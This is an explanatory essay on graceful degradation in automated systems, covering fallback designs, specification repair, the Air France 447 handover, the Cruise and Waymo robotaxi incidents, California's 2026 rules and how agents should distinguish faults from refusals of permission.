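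Using the prediction is worthwhile only if it is right often enough, which these bounds don't take into account. Suppose half of all seasons last 5 days and half last 20. Without predictions, the average cost is 12. With λ = 0.5, the average cost is lower than that only if more than about 79% of predictions are right. The bounds also apply only where a cost of up to three times the best is tolerable, as it is for a skier but may not be for a robot that could be damaged by hitting a wall.

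### A traffic signal that loses its language model

Some fallbacks have much weaker guarantees. Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, built a traffic-signal controller that uses a language model to turn messages about emergency vehicles, such as an ambulance's route, into a list of movements that need priority through the junction. A separate trained network then chooses one of eight permitted combinations of green lights.

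If the language model doesn't respond, the software clears the priority list. The network continues with data on queues and waiting times, but it no longer knows which way the ambulance is going. The researchers simulated such failures at different rates:

| Chance that the language model fails | Average wait, emergency vehicles | Average wait, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 s | 77.5 s |
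| 10% | 28.4 s | 76.8 s |
| 50% | 47.9 s | 76.2 s |
| 100% | 72.4 s | 74.9 s |

The junction keeps working, and traffic overall moves slightly faster without emergency priority. Emergency vehicles wait three times as long, but still less than the 91 seconds they wait under a fixed schedule.

The decline looks gradual only because the table shows averages. In each run, the language model either works or fails, so an ambulance that arrives during an outage gets none of the model's benefit.

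The fallback is simpler, but unlike the safety controller in a Simplex design, it is a learned network, and nobody has verified it. Payra and colleagues prove a limit on the loss from removing the emergency objective, but they state that this limit doesn't cover the complete fallback, in which the network also no longer receives information about the emergency. They measured the loss from the complete fallback in simulations of single junctions.

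The experiment also assumed that the software detects every failure. If the language model misreads the ambulance's direction, it may return a valid list that gives priority to the wrong road, and the fallback won't start. The simulated failures were unrelated to traffic, whereas a real disaster could overload the communication link just when ambulances need it.

### Weakening requirements when assumptions fail

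Engineers can require less of the existing controller instead of switching to another one. This matters in reactive synthesis, where software builds a controller from a list of assumptions about the environment and a list of guarantees. The controller provably keeps its guarantees as long as the assumptions hold. Once an assumption fails, the proof no longer restricts what the controller does.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) illustrates the problem with a pump in a coal mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. No controller can meet both requirements if high water and methane occur together, so the original specification assumes they never do. In the example, this assumption eventually fails.

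The simplest repair deletes the false assumption and one of the two rules. But the new controller then runs the pump all the time if the methane rule is deleted, and never runs it if the water rule is deleted. A better repair keeps the methane rule and requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. This changes the required behaviour only in the case that caused the conflict.

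Georgescu and colleagues built a program that searches for such repairs. It can add a condition to a rule, allow an exception, or replace "always" with "eventually". For example, one specification assumed that a shared data connection was never locked. After observing a lock, the program could instead assume that the connection would always eventually become available again, which helped it keep all the original guarantees.

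In all five case studies, the program found a repair that ranked above those made by deleting whole rules. The ranking prefers stronger guarantees, but it doesn't account for which guarantee matters most. It treats a flooded mine and an explosion alike as broken rules, so a person still has to decide which to prevent. The search is also too slow to run during an emergency, so engineers would have to anticipate likely violations and prepare the repairs beforehand. For the pump, it examined more than 4,500 specifications.

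The paper reports that the learned repair for the pump controller kept all the original guarantees, but the repair printed in its appendix weakens the methane rule. Under the weakened rule, the pump may run at the step after a methane reading if water and methane are both high at that step, as long as it eventually stops. The repair also assumes that high water and methane never occur together *while the pump is running*. The controller could make this assumption false by switching the pump on when both are high, and its guarantees would then no longer apply. A mining engineer might therefore reject a repair that satisfies the formal requirements.

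### Air France 447 and the handover to people

Many automated systems fall back to a person. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris handed control to its pilots over the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the investigators found that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The measured speeds temporarily disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to "alternate law", a simpler mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The captain had already left the cockpit, so two copilots had to take over.

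The procedure for unreliable airspeed readings was to fly with set nose angles and engine power, which don't require a speed reading. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for it. Neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed readings. Their control inputs took the aircraft outside its safe flight limits less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, before the captain returned.

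A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew did not recognise the stall or recover from it. The warning later stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on. The aircraft went from cruising at 35,000 feet to hitting the ocean within four and a half minutes, according to AeroSafety World (2012).

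The automation detected the fault and handed control to the crew as designed. Disconnecting was a reasonable response to inconsistent data, since an autopilot using a false airspeed could have caused a stall itself. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and kept control, so the handover did not make the accident inevitable.

In Simplex terms, the aircraft's state was probably recoverable by a crew ready to apply the procedure. But whether a state is recoverable depends on who or what takes over. The delivery robot's safety controller starts braking at once, but a person first has to work out what has happened, and the aircraft may leave its safe limits in the meantime.

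Someone ready to take over also needs practice at the task and information that the original fault has not corrupted. Reliable automation can reduce that practice, because pilots rarely fly by hand when the autopilot almost never disconnects. On Flight 447, the blocked probes both caused the handover and gave the crew false readings. Similarly, one electrical fault had disturbed both the controls and the instruments of the X-15-3.

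A handover therefore needs testing with the people who will take over, at moments they don't expect, because a pilot who knows that the autopilot is about to disconnect is already partly prepared. If nobody can take over in time, the machine has to stay safe on its own, which is easier for a robotaxi that can pull over than for an airliner over the Atlantic.

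## When stopping is safer than continuing

A robotaxi that pulls over has to keep driving for a few more seconds, and one that stops where it is may block the road. Either action can hurt people, so neither is automatically safe.

### The argument for continuing

Graceful degradation makes a system safer only when partial service is better than none. People who depend on a service suffer if it ends, so it can be worth keeping a damaged system running. But if its errors would harm people more than losing the service would, stopping it is safer.

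Running part of a service can be worse than stopping it, even though people often suffer when a service ends. An elevator whose brakes can hold only half the usual load is more dangerous than one that is out of order, because people would take the stairs instead of the broken one.

The argument also assumes that someone knows about the damage. If the fault is hidden, as when an agent adds up half a table without noticing that the rest is missing, users rely on the system as if it were intact.

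Harm can also grow with each step. If the payroll program's row numbers are off by one, every payment it sends goes to the wrong person. Stopping after 10 of 1,000 payments leaves 10 to recover and makes the other 990 late, while finishing the job leaves all 1,000 to recover.

Finally, a system that can continue may not be allowed to. A delivery robot that works perfectly still has to leave a building if the building's owner tells it to.

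### Comparing the expected harm

A simple rule covers the cases in which the system is allowed to continue:

continue if chance of harm × size of harm < expected cost of stopping

Suppose continuing has a 2% chance of causing 100 units of harm, so its expected harm is 2 units. The system should stop if the expected harm from stopping is 1 unit, as it might be in an empty car park, but continue if it is 5 units, as it might be in a live traffic lane.

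The system can make the wrong choice if its estimate of the chance of harm is inaccurate. In the car park, continuing is worthwhile only if that chance is below 1%, so a system that estimates 0.5% when the true figure is 2% will continue when it should stop. In the traffic lane the limit is 5%, so a system that estimates 2% when the true figure is 10% will make the same mistake.

An estimate of the risk of continuing can also be too low because it assumes that the diagnosis is right. Suppose a car's software is 80% sure of its diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, the chance of harm from continuing is 2%, but if it is wrong, the chance is 30%. The overall chance is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. Stopping in the traffic lane is then better, even though the most likely diagnosis favours continuing.

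The car could also wait briefly and ask a person. If waiting carries a penalty of 1 and the answer is always correct, the car continues in 80% of cases and stays put in the rest. The expected penalty is 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.6, lower than for continuing at once (7.6) or giving up at once (5). But if a slow answer raises the waiting penalty to 10, asking is the worst of the three choices.

Pulling over carries both the risk of driving further and the risk of stopping. If the car must drive one more stretch with a 2% chance of harm, and stopping there adds a loss of 1, the total expected loss is about 3, which is better than stopping in the lane. With three stretches, the chance of harm on the way rises to 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%, and the car should stop where it is.

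The rule requires comparing traffic jams and broken bones on a single scale, and people disagree about that scale. It also uses averages, so a designer may still want to forbid some actions outright because their worst possible result is intolerable.

### Minimal risk condition

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state in which an automated vehicle ends a trip it can't finish. The older California Code of Regulations defined this as a "low-risk operating condition". California DMV's January 2026 draft, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, instead describes a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued".

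The newer wording is more accurate, because a car can be stable and stopped in a very dangerous place, such as on a railway crossing. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a minimal risk condition doesn't have to have the lowest possible risk, despite its name.

An immediate stop can be unsafe for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding a hot object, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 framework for AI systems with physical bodies. Such a robot may first have to set the object down or move into a stable position, so designers have to define the minimal risk condition separately for each task and machine.

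### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise (2024) filed a law firm's investigation with a state regulator, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to Exponent, the car moved a second time mainly because its software classified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should end, but the software didn't accept its position as a place to stop because the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map.

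The car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never identified them as part of a person. It stopped the car because a check for malfunctions in the car itself detected that one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, a difference caused by the woman's body. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

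The harm comparison shows why moving was a bad choice even with the information the software had. The software already treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Suppose a side-impact classification is right 95% of the time and, when it is wrong, there is an even chance that a person is under the car. Moving then has a 2.5% chance of dragging someone, so its expected harm is at least 2.5 on the earlier scale. Waiting in the lane for half a minute would do much less harm.

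Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that waiting briefly for them is justified after any detected collision, even if it disrupts traffic. He suggests that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that moved out of the way so quickly.

Cruise paid for both parts of the investigation, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible. The account of the pullover is still credible because it reflects badly on Cruise. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

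Cruise faced the same decision for its whole fleet, because any car running that software might react to such a collision in the same way. Koopman criticises the company for keeping its cars on the road after the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise then recalled all 950 cars, and Krisher (2023) reported that the updated software would keep them stationary in similar cases.

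### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, robotaxis in the same city caused harm by standing still. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

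The count of 1,500 is hard to reconcile with a Waymo fleet of about 1,000 cars in San Francisco (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), but it may include cars that stalled more than once. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo explains what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

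A small increase in requests per car can cause such a backlog. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. They can keep up with 1,000 cars that each send one request an hour, but if each car sends three, the backlog grows by 1,800 requests an hour. After one hour, a new request has to wait 90 minutes.

Asking for help was therefore a sensible rule for one car but a bad one for the fleet. In the earlier calculation, asking was the best choice when the penalty for waiting was 1 and the worst when it was 10. Each stopped car can also do more harm when other cars have stopped too. On a street with two lanes in their direction, drivers can pass one stalled car, but two side by side block the street.

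The 7,000 crossings suggest that many of the waiting cars could have gone ahead safely, although that depends on how often a remote worker would have told them not to. Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. This also stopped the cars, but it did much less harm than hundreds of separate stalls. Parking them before the backlog formed would probably have prevented much of the disruption.

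Waymo then began to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections "more decisively". Cruise had made the opposite change to its software, so that its cars would stay put. If a company only makes its cars quicker to move or quicker to stop, it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Better information can reduce both. A car with information about a power cut has less need to check why a traffic light is dark, and a sensor under the Cruise car might have detected the trapped woman.

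### New rules and recalls in 2026

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), emergency officials can now close an area to these vehicles, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of being notified. Companies must also answer calls from police, firefighters and ambulance crews within 30 seconds. A car that stops and stays inside a closed area would not comply, so the rules treat stopping in the wrong place as a failure.

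Companies must also report every case in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists the required details, including how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars got stuck at once. Before this requirement, the state learned of such cases only from social media and the news. The reports should make it possible to estimate how much harm stopping causes.

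The rules also now let the state reduce a company's fleet, service area or hours, or require a person in the car, rather than only suspend or revoke its permit. This is a form of graceful degradation for a whole company, which can keep part of its service running while it fixes a problem.

Waymo's later recalls involved cars that drove where they should not have. Miller (2026) reported in June, in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, that Waymo cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reported that California banned the company's cars from freeways in November after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall, which covered closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person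 directs traffic. Neither report links the incidents to the changes Waymo made after the power cut.

### Limits in degraded mode

A system can run in a degraded mode between normal operation and a full stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that this mode needs an explicit boundary and shouldn't just be normal operation with worse performance. A robot with a faulty camera might move at half speed, stay out of areas with people, and refuse tasks that require seeing small objects. Without such limits, it would attempt the same tasks as before and do them less safely.

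Cruise had defined five degraded states for malfunctions in its cars, which Exponent's analysis reproduces:

| State | What the car may still do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Work normally until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Finish the current trip, under stricter limits if needed, then return for repair |
| 3 | Pull over to a safe place and wait for staff |
| 4 | Slow down gradually and stop outside intersections and other high-risk areas |
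| 5 | Stop quickly in its lane |

The states restrict what the car does as its abilities shrink. In state 5, it may stop in a live lane because it can no longer be trusted to reach a better place. But the states depend on the condition of the car, and nothing in the car was broken before the crash. States based on internal faults can't limit what a car does when it is working properly but has misjudged what is underneath it.

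The framework also requires that, before normal operation resumes, the problem be resolved and someone with the authority to do so renew permission to continue. Suppose a robot arm stops because its camera has failed. When the camera works again, the robot still has to check whether anyone has moved the parts it was assembling. If a person stopped the arm to reach into it, the arm should not restart just because the camera works.

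By this standard, the Cruise car resumed far too early. It stopped after hitting someone, then moved again before its software had located her or a person had approved the movement. Similarly, California's new rules require a company that wants a restriction lifted to submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

Automatic recovery attempts need a limit. If each attempt to free a jammed part has a 2% chance of breaking it, ten attempts have about an 18% chance. The framework recommends a fixed maximum number of attempts, since wear, delay and staff work also add up.

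The framework is a survey with proposals, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how much these measures reduce accidents. Its suggestion to record safety and task success separately is useful, because an ordinary success rate would favour a robot that forces its way past a person to deliver a parcel over one that safely gives up and waits.

### Faults and refusals of permission

A system that is good at getting around obstacles needs to recognise which ones it should respect. If a tool doesn't respond, an agent can reasonably try another, because nobody intended the failure. If the agent lacks permission to read a file, someone may have decided that it shouldn't see the contents. Getting them another way would defeat that decision, even if each step were technically possible.

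Similarly, a driver is allowed to steer around a fallen branch on a freeway ramp but not around a barrier that closes the ramp. A planner that classifies space only as blocked or free would treat the two alike, since both block the lane. The Waymo cars that entered construction sites probably failed to recognise the closures, but the result was the same as if they had ignored them.

The system should not use the harm comparison to decide whether to respect a refusal. The person who closed the ramp may know about a hole behind the barrier that no sensor can detect from the road, in which case the car's estimate of the risk would be far too low. A refusal is most useful when the system's estimate is wrong, and it loses that use if the system can overrule it whenever the estimate looks favourable.

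Refusals can also be mistakes, such as when an administrator forgets to renew an agent's access. The agent should still report the problem instead of working around it, because someone with authority can often correct the mistake in minutes. If the agent can't tell whether it has encountered a fault or a refusal, asking usually causes much less trouble than violating a real restriction.

A robot's permission to act can also end in the middle of a task. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a robot lose the abilities that depend on an expired authorisation or a lost connection, but keep the local functions that hold loads, brake and maintain balance. A robot carrying a patient when its permission ends should still put the patient down safely. Designers need to agree on such final steps in advance so that the robot doesn't invent its own exceptions.

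Some limits can be built into the vehicle. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires companies to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the areas the companies have declared. A car that misjudges the risk then still can't drive itself across the boundary, as long as it has its position right.

### Reserve that runs out unseen

A system can perform as well as before after losing its spare, as Cliff did, but it is then much more likely to fail completely. Suppose a machine has two pumps and needs only one, and each pump has a 1% chance of failing on any day. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both on the same day is 0.01% while both work. After one has failed, the chance of losing the other the next day is 1%, a hundred times higher.

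The same problem can go unnoticed with a fuel tank or battery, because a car drives as well at 15% charge as at 90%. In July 2026, Trock reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock had run out of power and blocked traffic for hours. Sending cars back to the depot at a fixed charge level can fail in heavy traffic. If the trip back normally uses 6% of the battery but a traffic jam triples that to 18%, a car that turns back at 10% will run out of power on the way.

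Under the framework, a robot should therefore accept a task only if it has enough power left for a safe recovery, not just enough to finish the task if all goes well. The framework also lists signs of a shrinking safety margin, such as frequent replanning, longer task times and more frequent activation of safety limits. A success rate doesn't capture these signs because none of them is a failure. It gives the same score to an agent that answers correctly on its first attempt and one that needs five, although the latter may be one fault away from giving no answer.

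Operators can see the loss only if the system reports how it achieved a result as well as whether it did. For software, that means counting retries and fallbacks. Pairs of pumps need their spare tested, and robotaxi fleets need several measures, including the number of requests for help and how many more the remote staff could handle. Each of Waymo's 7,000 successful crossings looked like normal service, even as the capacity to answer requests was running out. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at a March 2026 hearing to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car.
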